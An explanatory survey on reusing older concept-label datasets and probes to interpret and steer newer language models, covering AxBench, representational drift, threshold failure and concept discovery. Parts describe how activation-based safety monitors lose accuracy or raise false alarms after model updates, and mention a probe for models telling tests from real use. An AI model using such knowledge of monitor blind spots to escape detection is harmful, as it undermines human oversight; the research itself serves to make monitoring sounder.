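# Reusing old concept-label datasets to interpret newer AI models

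## Concept labels, probes and the parts that can be frozen

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a neural network represents internally. They often use text that people or other models have labelled with concepts, such as "true statement" or "harmful request". Many of these datasets come from work on one model, and researchers later reuse them to interpret another. The results may then describe the labels better than they describe the new model.

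The difficulty exists even for a single model. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) re-examined published classifiers that had predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal states of Llama-2-Chat, an older chat model from Meta, with 94 to 98% accuracy. Garg then trained a classifier on only the wording of the conversations, and it was 92 to 98% accurate. The conversations were role-play written to reveal these attributes, so the high scores don't establish whether Llama-2-Chat represents them. The same conversations would probably produce high scores with a newer model for the same reason.

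### Activations, concepts and labels

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) tested open models including Qwen2.5-3B, which has 2,048 dimensions, and Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096. To get a single vector for a whole text, researchers pick a layer and take either the activation at the last token or the average over all tokens.

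*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) uses "concept" to mean, roughly, a pattern the model has learned to represent, described in terms a person can understand. A concept can be as shallow as "words starting with anti-" or as broad as legal terminology. A concept list holds only the names or descriptions of the concepts to look for. A concept-label dataset adds examples, each marked as containing the concept (a positive) or lacking it (a negative). Such datasets can be small. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark whose concept list comes from one family of models, uses 144 training examples per concept.

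A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept in a language model's activations. Researchers run the labelled examples through the model, store the activations and fit the probe to them, leaving the model unchanged.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A language model then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a short description, such as "references to the 1980s". According to Feldhus and Kopf, the main reason for labelling features afterwards, rather than starting from a fixed set of concepts, is that a fixed set may leave out things the model has learned. The dictionary is specific to one layer of one model, but the descriptions are ordinary text that anyone can copy into a concept list for a different model.

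### The difference-in-means probe

The simplest probe in common use needs only two averages. Take the activations of all the positive examples at one layer and average them, do the same for the negatives, and subtract:

$$w = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

Here $\mu_{+}$ is the mean activation of the positives and $\mu_{-}$ the mean activation of the negatives. The vector $w$ is the concept direction, and it points from the average negative to the average positive. To score a new text with activation $h$, multiply the matching coordinates of $h$ and $w$ and add up the products:

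$$s = h \cdot w$$

The probe flags the text if $s$ reaches a threshold $T$. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) sets $T$ halfway between the two groups' average scores. Many other probes, including logistic regression, find $w$ by minimising classification errors instead of subtracting means, but they score and flag text in much the same way.

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark used the method on true and false statements, for instance that the Spanish word "carne" means "meat". *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) applies it to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in 25 models and mentions earlier uses on sentence plausibility and political orientation.

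The same direction can also be used to change what the model does. Steering means altering activations while the model runs, often by replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Marks and Tegmark scaled their direction so that adding it would move the average false statement to the average true one, then measured whether the model went on to label false statements as true. A direction that reads a concept well may still steer badly. Balp-Straffon and colleagues studied cases in which a developer's instructions to Llama-3.1-8B contradict the user's. Without steering, the model followed the developer in 13.2% of its coherent answers. Steering with the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this only to 15.6%, while steering with an average of four other probe directions raised it to 53.0%. Showing that a probe still reads a concept on a new model therefore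 does not show that its direction still steers that model.

AUROC and the false-positive rate both measure a probe's quality. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends only on how the scores rank the examples, not on any threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless examples that the probe flags at its chosen threshold. This rate matters when a probe runs on real traffic, because nearly all of that traffic is harmless. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when choosing thresholds for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

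### Five parts, and how each one ages

A working detector consists of a concept list, example texts, the labels on those texts, a fitted probe and a threshold. A team can freeze any of these, keeping it unchanged while the model changes. When someone says an old dataset no longer works, the problem could be in any of the five parts, and some take much more work to fix than others.

A concept list becomes outdated mainly because it lacks newer concepts. For example, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of contrasting prompts to build a probe for an internal distinction between being tested and being in real use. A list written before this was a concern would have no entry for it. Work on the existing entries would not reveal the gap, since every probe built from the list could still score perfectly.

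Example texts become outdated when they stop resembling what the model reads, which can happen even if the model hasn't changed. Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe on short prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it missed about 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks buried in very long prompts. This problem is more likely with models that accept longer inputs than their predecessors. Texts can also be narrow from the start. One language model wrote all the examples for *What are They Thinking?* (2026) from one prompt, and the paper warns that accuracy on held-out examples from that same source may be misleading.

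Whether a label goes out of date depends on what it describes. The sentence about "carne" is true whichever model reads it, so its label stays correct for newer models. Other labels record what a particular model did. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) sorts its examples by the model's own answers, because it aims to study what the model internally treats as valid. Another model may answer the same texts differently, so these labels have to be collected again for each new model. Labels about the text can also go out of date if people redraw the category. Successive releases of Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful prompts and responses, changed its list of hazards, so a prompt filed under an old heading may now belong under a different one.

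A fitted probe goes out of date when the concept's direction in the model's activation space changes, which is generally called representational drift. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) counts a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more as a big drop, and a probe that ends below 0.70 as unusable, whatever its starting AUROC. The usual remedy is to refit the probe by training a new one on the new model's activations with the same labelled examples.

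A probe's threshold can become outdated even when the probe still ranks texts as well as before. If a change to the model raises every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but some harmless texts that used to score below the threshold now score above it. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured one such case, in which the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while AUROC changed by less than 0.01.

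### A worked example

Suppose activations have only two coordinates. On the old model, the positives average (3, 1) and the negatives average (1, 1). Subtracting gives w = (2, 0), so the probe uses only the first coordinate. The average positive scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6 and the average negative scores 2. The threshold halfway between them is 4.

Now the same texts go through a new model. The negatives still average (1, 1), but the positives average (1, 3). The new model separates the two groups along the second coordinate, by the same distance as the old model did.

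| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Average positive | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Average negative | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Average scores with the old probe, w = (2, 0) | 6 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Average scores with a refitted probe, w = (0, 2) | | 6 and 2 |

The old probe gives both groups an average score of 2. The average positive is now well under the threshold, and if the two groups are equally spread out along the first coordinate, AUROC falls to about 0.5. Refitting on the same texts with the same labels gives w = (0, 2), which separates the groups as well as before. The labels still work, so the problem was the old probe, though someone who saw only the low AUROC might conclude that the new model had lost the concept or that the dataset was too old. Real cases often look like this. In a sample of 42 of Duan's tests, refitting recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance.

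Changing the numbers produces the other kinds of failure. If the new model shifts every activation by one unit along the first coordinate, positives average (4, 1) and negatives average (2, 1). The old probe scores these averages 8 and 4. The ranking is unchanged, but the average negative now scores exactly at the old threshold and is flagged. Raising the threshold to 6 fixes this without changing the probe.

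If both groups instead average (1, 1) on the new model, then w = (0, 0) and the refitted probe gives every input the same score. The new model may not represent the concept, or may represent it at another layer or in a form that a difference of averages cannot detect. The old texts may also fail to bring out the concept in this model. The failed refit is not enough to tell which explanation is right, so the next step would be to try other layers, other kinds of probe and fresh examples.

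A successful refit doesn't show that the old labels are correct. The researcher usually tests the new probe on held-out examples from the same dataset, so if the labels share a consistent error, the probe can get a high AUROC by reproducing it. Similarly, in the conversations that Garg examined, a probe can score well by detecting wording that reveals the answer, because the held-out examples contain the same clues. Refitting can show that the new model's activations still distinguish the two labeled groups, but someone needs to read the texts and the concept list to judge whether those groups are still the right ones to study.

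### Updates and new generations

How much a team can freeze depends on how much the two models differ. Duan defines an update as a change to an existing model's weights, or to the numerical precision of its computation, that leaves the architecture and the tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens) unchanged. Fine-tuning (further training on new data) and quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory) both count as updates under this definition. Shire and Kim also include version increments, such as Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, as long as the number of parameters and the width of the activations stay the same.

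After an update of this kind, the old probe still runs because the new activations have the right number of coordinates and the layers line up. It returns a score for every text, so people may not notice that the scores have become wrong. The inputs can also change slightly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds a default block of system text to a user's message, which its predecessor did not, so the model receives a frozen example in a different form.

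A new generation is a separately trained model, often with a different width or number of layers. Shire and Kim's rule excludes the step from Gemma-2 to Gemma-3, two generations of Google's open models, because their activations differ in width. A list of weights for one cannot multiply a vector from the other. Bakker and Louizos point out that even models of the same width can use different coordinate systems, so the first coordinate in one may be unrelated to the first coordinate in the other. Without a way to translate between the two spaces, the old probe and its threshold can't be used on the new model. The new model may therefore need newly collected labelled activations, a new choice of layer, and a new probe that someone has to fit and validate. The concept list, the texts and any labels that describe the texts can be reused unchanged because they don't depend on a model's coordinate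 system.

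## How labels made from one model reach later models

The concepts in AxBench's data began as descriptions of features in Google's Gemma 2 models. By late 2026, researchers had used the concepts and their examples on Gemma 3, Llama and Qwen models.

### From Gemma 2 features to a list of concepts

Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Neuronpedia, a website for looking up SAE features, publishes descriptions of their features. In November 2024, Wu and colleagues copied from the site up to 16,000 descriptions for each of four Gemma Scope SAEs. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4o-mini had written most of them. Typical descriptions include "references to rental services and associated equipment" and "terms related to root in mathematical contexts".

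The four SAEs belong to layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts for each of these layers and called the result Concept500. They also released a larger set, Concept16K, with 15,582 concepts from the smaller model and 16,000 from the larger one. It has over 1.1 million training examples for each model.

Gemma-2-9B was the largest model the team could test because the concept list for Gemma Scope's Gemma-2-27B SAEs was not public.

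AxBench had also applied the descriptions to a different model before anyone else reused them. They came from SAEs for the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which has had no training to follow instructions. AxBench used them on the instruction-tuned version because no SAEs existed for it.

### Writing the examples

Training a probe requires example texts, so Wu and colleagues had gpt-4o-mini write some to match each concept description. gpt-4o-mini first classified each concept as text, code or mathematics. The team then drew 72 instructions in that genre from public datasets, and gpt-4o-mini worked the concept into its answer to each one, even if that made the answer less coherent. In one positive example for "terms related to online gambling and casinos", it responds to a request to list minor noble houses from *A Song of Ice and Fire* by comparing the houses to slot machines and roulette chips.

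Every concept uses the same 72 negatives, which are ordinary answers from the Gemma model that the team planned to steer. That model therefore wrote half of each training set. When the dataset is reused on a later model, the negatives still lack the concept, but they no longer show how the model being studied answers without steering.

A text is labeled positive because its prompt asked for the concept. These labels stay valid when the model changes, as labels on true and false statements do. A full training set costs about $0.008 per concept, or roughly $4 for 500 concepts, so a later team saves very little money by reusing an old one.

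However, texts written to order also contain clues to their labels. In AxBench, a classifier that used only word counts, not a model's internals, detected the concepts with an average AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.942 for difference-in-means probes. Wu and colleagues attribute the word-count classifier's success to statistical biases in model-generated text. If a probe on Gemma 3 or Llama scored 0.94 on the same texts, that would be weak evidence that the model represents the concepts, for the same reason as with the conversations that Garg examined.

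The descriptions are also only a loose record of what Gemma 2's features respond to. Each concept has a source feature, which should respond to texts that match its description. On the AxBench texts, these source features had an average AUROC of only 0.695. Using the labelled training examples to pick the best feature for each concept raised the average to 0.917. The SAEs therefore often had a feature that tracked the concept, but in many cases it was not the feature whose description had supplied the concept.

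The switch from base to instruction-tuned model can't explain the low score, because the source features did even worse on Gemma-2-9B, where the SAEs' descriptions came from the instruction-tuned version. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic descriptions, which lean towards individual words and miss more abstract ideas. The list therefore contains less information about Gemma 2 than its origin suggests, and a team that reuses it on another model mostly gets a large and varied set of topics.

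Wu and colleagues also swapped the concept lists between the two Gemma 2 models. They used ReFT-r1, a method that learns one direction per concept for both detection and steering, to train directions on Gemma-2-2B for the concepts from Gemma-2-9B, and vice versa. They then used the directions for the same concepts in both models to fit a linear map between the two activation spaces. On concepts held out of the fitting, directions translated from the 2B to the 9B model detected concepts with an AUROC of 0.974, compared with 0.966 for directions trained on the 9B model itself. The translated directions were worse at steering, scoring 0.541 compared with 0.630 on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2, which combines presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

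### Gemma 2 concepts on Gemma 3

In May 2025, a team with the same first author applied the concepts to the next generation of Gemma. Their paper, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), introduced RePS, a method for training steering vectors and similar interventions. RePS uses pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. It trains the intervention to favour the answer with the concept when researchers want to add the concept, and the answer without it when they want to remove it.

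The team tested RePS on Concept500 with Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, then with Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B. For the two newer models, they used 100 concepts from the list for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They used the Neuronpedia lists so that others could compare the results with earlier AxBench evaluations. They stopped at 100 concepts because they had limited computing power. The experiment didn't require any features from Gemma 3 because it tested only whether a trained intervention could make the model bring up a given topic.

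The team kept the concept list but changed almost everything else. They trained new interventions on Gemma 3 and chose new layers, 22 for the 12B model and 24 for the 27B model. They also made the steering strengths for the vectors ten times as large and raised the limit on answers from 128 to 768 tokens.

Wu and colleagues also changed the examples. In an appendix, they report that steering scores on the AxBench data differed significantly between text, code and mathematics concepts, and they suspected that the way AxBench selects instructions was the cause. AxBench builds the training examples for a mathematics concept on school mathematics problems, but its steering test uses general instructions for every concept, so a vector trained on one kind of instruction has to work on another. Prompting, which means telling the model to include the concept, needs no training and so avoids this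 problem. If Wu and colleagues are right, AxBench made trained methods look worse relative to prompting than they were.

For Gemma 3, the team fixed the flaw by taking all instructions from the general text pool. In the subset that supplied the 100 concepts, 25.6% of the concepts were about code and 7.6% about mathematics, so the flaw could have affected about a third of them. It was unrelated to the age of the labels, and a team using the data on Gemma 2 alone would have had the same problem.

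The team kept the concepts so that scores could be compared across model generations, but the repair made that comparison harder. Steering vectors trained with RePS scored 0.892 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, 1.230 on Gemma-3-12B and 1.269 on Gemma-3-27B. Prompting scored 1.075, 1.486 and 1.547 on the same models. Between the two generations, the team changed the training examples, the number of concepts and the maximum answer length. They also found that a longer limit alone raised prompting scores for almost all the models they checked. The results can therefore be used to rank methods within Gemma 3, but not to measure how much easier Gemma 3 is to steer than Gemma 2.

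The old list was also unsuitable for an experiment in the paper that tested whether a user could persuade a model to ignore an instruction to avoid something. The team instead wrote 20 new concepts as rules, such as "use only capital letters" and "respond with emojis", and described them as more restrictive than the Gemma Scope concepts. A short program can check whether an answer follows such a rule, whereas a language model has to judge whether an answer contains "terms related to online gambling".

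### Two uses from autumn 2026

In *MetaSteer* (September 2026), Jafari, Xue and Salim used the concepts outside the Gemma family. Their method trains one set of small changes to a model's attention weights, which control how information moves between tokens, and uses the same set for every concept. The training data come from Concept16K and its second version, Concept16K-v2. They trained and tested MetaSteer separately on six models: Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B.

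MetaSteer beat prompting on AxBench's combined score for all six models, including by 1.55 to 1.32 on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.59 to 1.53 on Qwen3-4B. Developers can therefore steer Llama and Qwen models towards topics that came from descriptions of Gemma features. The steering scores don't measure whether those topics cover what Llama and Qwen represent.

Jafari and colleagues used a different list to study the geometry of steering, taking 150 concepts from another 2026 paper. For each concept, they compared the effect of MetaSteer with that of a single fixed direction. The two effects matched more closely for broad changes, such as a switch of language or output format, than for changes in how a text develops its argument. A list made up largely of topics and word types, like the one from Gemma Scope, would have been poorly suited to finding that difference.

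*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) kept the concepts in Concept500 but replaced the examples. The paper introduced SteerScope, a set of 15 measures of how well steering works and what it damages, and compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V3.2, a newer language model, wrote 72 pairs of answers for each concept, with both answers in a pair responding to the same instruction. Because DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote both answers, the negative examples no longer come from the model under study. The prompts used to request the answers still came from AxBench.

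SteerScope also uses AxBench's judge, gpt-4o-mini, which rates whether a steered answer contains the concept, stays relevant to the instruction and reads fluently. To support this choice, Yang and colleagues cite AxBench's check of the judge, in which five people each rated 30 answers from Gemma-2-9B. The correlation between the judge's ratings and the people's was 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 among the people. Because the check covered only one model's answers, it gives less support for using the judge on answers from other steered models.

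The four papers kept and renewed different parts of the data:

| Paper | Concept list | Examples and labels | Trained interventions | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, AxBench | New, from Neuronpedia | New, from gpt-4o-mini and Gemma 2 | New, plus existing Gemma Scope SAEs | Gemma-2-2B and 9B |
| Wu and colleagues, RePS | Kept; 100 concepts for Gemma 3 | Extended for Gemma 2; new instruction selection for Gemma 3 | New | Gemma-2-2B and 9B, Gemma-3-12B and 27B |
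| Jafari and colleagues, MetaSteer | Kept, from Concept16K and its second version | Taken from the same two datasets | New for each model | Two models each from Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 |
| Yang and colleagues, SteerScope | Kept | New, from DeepSeek-V3.2 | New for most methods; existing Gemma Scope SAEs | Gemma-2-2B and 9B |

None of these papers applied a direction trained on one generation of models to another generation unchanged. The concept list stayed in use longest, even though new examples would have cost only a few dollars and the same website could have supplied new concepts.

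### How old labels keep new methods on old models

Reusing a familiar dataset can also have the opposite effect and keep researchers working on the models it was built for. In SteerScope, Yang and colleagues tested only Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, even though several of the methods they compared date from 2026 and the RePS paper had used the same concept list on Gemma 3 seventeen months earlier.

The choice of layer also followed precedent. The experiments used layer 20 in both models for all steering methods that act at a single point, because the developers of three earlier methods had trained and tested there. Layer 20 is about 77% of the way through the smaller model but only 48% of the way through the larger one. Using the same layer number makes results easier to compare with earlier papers, but it doesn't correspond to the same stage of processing in the two models.

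SteerScope probably uses Gemma 2 for similar reasons. Two of its methods use features from Gemma Scope, and another, HyperSteer, uses a second network that its developers had already trained to match each Gemma 2 model. To move the comparison to Gemma 3, the team would have had to find or train replacements, or drop those methods. They could have reused the concept names without any work, as the RePS and MetaSteer papers show. Researchers more likely stay with the older models because of the combination of labels, trained SAEs, published scores and agreed layers that has built up around them.

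This matters for SteerScope's main result, which is that no activation-steering method made the concept more prominent than prompting did without also causing more side effects. A-PSR, one of the strongest methods, raised the concept's presence on Gemma-2-9B by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but it also worsened 11 measures of language quality, ability and safety by an average of 12% of their range.

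How prompting compares with steering depends heavily on the model. In AxBench, prompting scored about 0.7 on Gemma-2-2B and about 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B, while difference-in-means steering scored no more than 0.33 on either. But prompting did worse on the larger model in the RePS experiment where users tried to override a rule placed at the start of the prompt. Its score fell from 0.561 on Gemma-2-9B to 0.275 on Gemma-3-27B, because larger models also followed the user's contrary instruction more readily. A ranking from two models released in 2024 may still hold for their successors, but results from Gemma 2 alone can't establish whether it does.

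### Two collections from 2023

Researchers made concept lists from models' activations before SAEs became common. In *Can LLMs Facilitate Interpretation of Pre-trained Language Models?*, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) clustered the activations of words in context from BERT and similar models, which predate today's chat models, and used ChatGPT to name each cluster. They released 39,000 annotated concepts and showed how to use such annotations to train probes and interpret individual neurons.

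These concepts depend more on their source models than the AxBench examples do. An AxBench text is positive because its writer included the concept as requested, whereas a word belongs to one of the 39,000 clusters because an older model placed it near the other members. If a researcher used the clusters as positive examples for a new model, a probe might fail simply because the new model groups words differently from BERT, even if ChatGPT's names still fit the clusters.

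In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used a collection of true and false statements to train classifiers on the activations of two Meta models, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2. The statements cover simple facts about subjects such as cities, animals, chemical elements and companies. Marks and Tegmark soon reused the statements about companies in their own work on truth, and researchers were still training probes on the collection in 2026.

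These statements do not need to be relabeled for a new model. Their limits come from the choice of subject matter. A probe trained on them learns to separate correct from incorrect statements of simple fact, whichever model supplies the activations.

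## Three views on reusing old labels

Researchers disagree about what to do with old labels when they study a new model. Some would keep the labels and refit only the probe. Others would retest the probe or collect new examples whenever the model changes. A third group would look for whatever the new model has learned, without starting from a list of concepts. Few people hold one of these views for every purpose, and many of the arguments come from papers mainly about other topics.

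### Keep the labels

A label that describes a text stays correct when the model changes, so a team with a new model only has to refit the probe. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, notes that a probe needs only a few hundred labelled examples. Collecting them again for every release would still take a lot of work in total. Each of the four base models Tsatsos studied had at least two successors within months.

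The other argument for keeping labels is that they make results comparable. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), interpretability has no widely accepted benchmarks, and researchers judge different kinds of method by different measures, so it is hard to tell which improvements are real. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this with a benchmark of four tasks that anyone can use to compare methods for locating a concept or a computation inside a model.

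MIB's examples come in fixed pairs. In one task, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Researchers also run the model on a changed version of the sentence, copy some of the activations from that run into the original run, and see whether the answer changes. If the changed version contains a randomly chosen name, the test is whether the model ranks the right name above a random one. A different change would test something else, so Mueller and colleagues fix the pairs to make sure every team runs the same test. On these pairs, SAE features located concepts no better than individual neurons did, and a supervised method did best.

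A shared set also lets a team check its own work. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) used 100 of AxBench's Gemma concepts to steer Qwen2.5-32B. It first ran its prompting baseline on Gemma-2-9B and scored 1.079, almost the same as the published 1.075. This check required both the old concepts and the old model, because the published score was for that combination.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a different reason for a fixed concept list. Two equally accurate models can yield contradictory explanations of the same output. The paper trains models to work through a shared library of over 33,000 concepts, so that explanations use the same terms even when the weights differ. It built this library from scratch, using a language model to tag 44 million passages of text and then grouping the tags into concepts. It rejected lists derived from SAEs because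 a direction can stand out statistically without matching any idea a person would recognise. This argument supports keeping a list for a long time if it is good, but not just because it already exists.

### Renew or revalidate for each model

Duan describes activation monitors as "tied to the representation geometry of a specific checkpoint", meaning one saved version of a model. Filters that read only text, such as Llama Guard, are easier to reuse. Duan concludes that after any fine-tuning, developers should retest a probe on the updated model before relying on it.

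Developers of working monitors describe similar limits. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) applies one fixed policy to one target model, and the paper leaves open whether it would work on other deployed systems. A language model supplied the labels, and the developers excluded passages without a label from both training and testing, so the probe's scores don't measure its performance on those passages.

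Old examples can also differ from what a new model reads and writes. AxBench's positive examples are single answers to short instructions, but a newer model may mostly produce long chains of reasoning and calls to other software.

Two experiments show that a probe's score can fall sharply on a new dataset. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe for malicious requests on Gemma-3-4B was 99.2% accurate on data like its training data but 33.1% accurate on AdvBench, a separate set of harmful requests. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained probes on several datasets at once, leaving out a different one each time. The best average AUROC on the left-out dataset was 0.918, compared with 0.998 when the probes had seen examples from every dataset. With fixed thresholds, the probes did much worse, and on one dataset all five kinds scored below 3%. The paper's explanation is that the probes had learned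 a mixture of the user's intent and surface traits of the training datasets.

Neither experiment changed the model, so the failures came from the examples. A defender of old labels could answer that the probes needed more varied data, not newer data. But new models often handle new kinds of text, and the old test set can't reveal problems with text it doesn't contain. On this view, researchers therefore need at least a fresh set of labelled test examples drawn from the text the current model handles, even if they keep the old training examples.

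### Discover concepts afresh

A probe can only detect concepts that are on the list. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, make the same point about standard evaluations, which "can only detect what they were designed to measure". Feldhus and Kopf add that datasets with human-made labels exclude any concept that isn't obvious to a human observer. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, go further, arguing that humans and machines have different concepts, so people will need new words for some of what models represent. On this view, even a very long list of concepts in ordinary English would be incomplete.

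The problem matters most when a developer releases a new model, because nobody yet knows what has changed. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, wanted to find "unknown unknowns", tendencies that no existing evaluation covers. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary of features for two models. Their version reserves some features for each model and shares the rest. It needs only the two models' activations on the same text, not concept labels.

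Comparing Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party only in Qwen, and one for American exceptionalism only in Llama. Changing the activation of the Communist Party feature increased or decreased Qwen's censorship of sensitive topics. In another comparison, they found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text. A researcher might have guessed some of these features in advance and built a dataset for them, but the crosscoder has the advantage of not requiring this.

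### Known and unknown concepts

SAEs had done poorly in several large tests by 2025, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made them a lower priority. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that those tests covered only half of what SAEs are for. They distinguish between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. In the first, the researcher supplies the concept, for instance by asking whether a text mentions dogs or by telling a model to be less sycophantic. In the second, the researcher is looking for the concept, as when someone asks what makes people click on a headline. "Unknown" means only that the researcher couldn't have named the answer beforehand. The answer could be a familiar concept such as surprise, whose effect on clicks may be new to the researcher.

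The negative results concern known concepts. In one study of 113 classification tasks, probes on SAE features did no better than probes on ordinary activations. AxBench found that simpler methods beat SAEs at both detection and steering. Peng and colleagues offer two reasons. An SAE only approximates the original activation, so it loses some of the information that a probe could use. In steering, SAEs compete with prompting, and developers train chat models to follow prompts.

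The positive results concern concepts that researchers had not specified in advance. In one study, researchers looked for ideas that predict how many readers engage with a headline. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the features that predicted engagement and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than using topic models or asking a language model directly. Another study examined how a model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggests that it had planned the rhyme. Few researchers would have thought to build a labelled dataset for "rabbit" at that position.

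Discovery can also tolerate errors that would ruin a detector. If a "protest" feature misses half of the headlines about protests, a monitor built on it misses them too. But a researcher who is only looking for ideas can read the feature's description, label the headlines directly for protest and test whether the label predicts engagement. The researcher no longer needs the SAE at that point, and the only harm from a bad feature is time spent testing a false lead.

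Peng and colleagues cite some encouraging results for SAEs on known concepts. They also acknowledge that someone might think the most important problems involve known concepts. A company that wants to block requests for help with cyberattacks, for example, already knows what it is looking for. The distinction between known and unknown concepts gives that company a reason to use an ordinary probe and labelled dataset.

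### Discovered features need names and checks

A discovered feature still needs a description. *Follow the Features* (2026) used Gemma Scope 2, the successor to the SAEs used in AxBench, to choose training data for other models. The paper looked up its four most important features on Neuronpedia and found that only one had both a description and example texts to support it. Neuronpedia can generate descriptions automatically, but the paper calls the cost a barrier.

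Researchers also need to check that a feature's name is right. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) calls correlation with task labels the most direct check, but warns about the number of features involved. If a researcher tests 16,000 features that are unrelated to the labels at the usual 5% significance level, about 800 will appear to match by chance. An existing dataset is the obvious source of labels for this check.

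A more basic doubt is whether SAEs find the features a model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, even though they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. On real activations, SAEs with some parts fixed at random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that SAEs trained from different random starting points shared only 30% of their features. Two teams could therefore search the same model for features and get rather different lists.

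Discovery does not require an SAE either. Kempf and colleagues compared an SAE method with a simpler one, in which a language model reads pairs of answers from two models and summarises the differences. The two methods were about equally accurate on new prompts. The SAE method tended to find details, such as more pipe and hyphen characters, where the simpler method found that one model used more tables. These results weaken the case for SAEs more than the case for open-ended search.

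### Combining the views

The views conflict less when the five parts of a detector are considered separately. Someone can keep a concept list, update the examples and still search for concepts missing from the list.

| Part | Keep the labels | Renew or revalidate | Discover afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept list | Keep | Keep, and add what is missing | Derive from the new model |
| Examples | Keep | Add or substitute text from the new model | Collect after naming a concept |
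| Labels | Keep if they describe the text | Collect again if they describe the model's behaviour | Create to check each discovery |
| Probe | Refit | Retest after an update; refit if it fails | Not needed for the search |
| Threshold | Reset after refitting | Reset on current harmless text | Not needed for the search |

Several teams already combine parts of old datasets with new data. Yang and colleagues kept AxBench's concepts and had a newer model write the examples. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) kept 100 of the concepts but took the examples from the model under study, which answered each question once normally and once with an instruction to express the concept. Bakker and Louizos kept existing safety prompts, had each model write its own answers and used Llama Guard to give the answers new labels. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026)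 found AxBench's concepts unsuitable and, without using any discovery method, wrote 150 of its own, from formatting habits to whole personas.

### Four questions that divide the views

The representational convergence hypothesis holds that different models organise concepts more alike as they become more capable. If so, a list that worked on one model should suit the next, and teams may even be able to translate old probes. If new models rely on important concepts that have no counterpart in older ones, an inherited list will miss them, which would favour discovery. The failure of a translated probe wouldn't settle whether the old list is still suitable, because Bakker and Louizos found that a probe can fail to transfer even when a new probe detects the same property well. In that case, the team can keep the list and train a new probe.

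*Does a fitted probe still work after an update?* Tsatsos uses the term "preserved-representation assumption" for the idea that a successor model keeps a concept in nearly the same form, so the old classifier still works. If both AUROC and the false-positive rate hold up, teams can keep even the probe and threshold unchanged. If AUROC falls but refitting on the old examples restores it, the labels are still good, but the probe needs regular retesting. If refitting works only with fresh examples, the problem is in the old texts, which favors renewing them.

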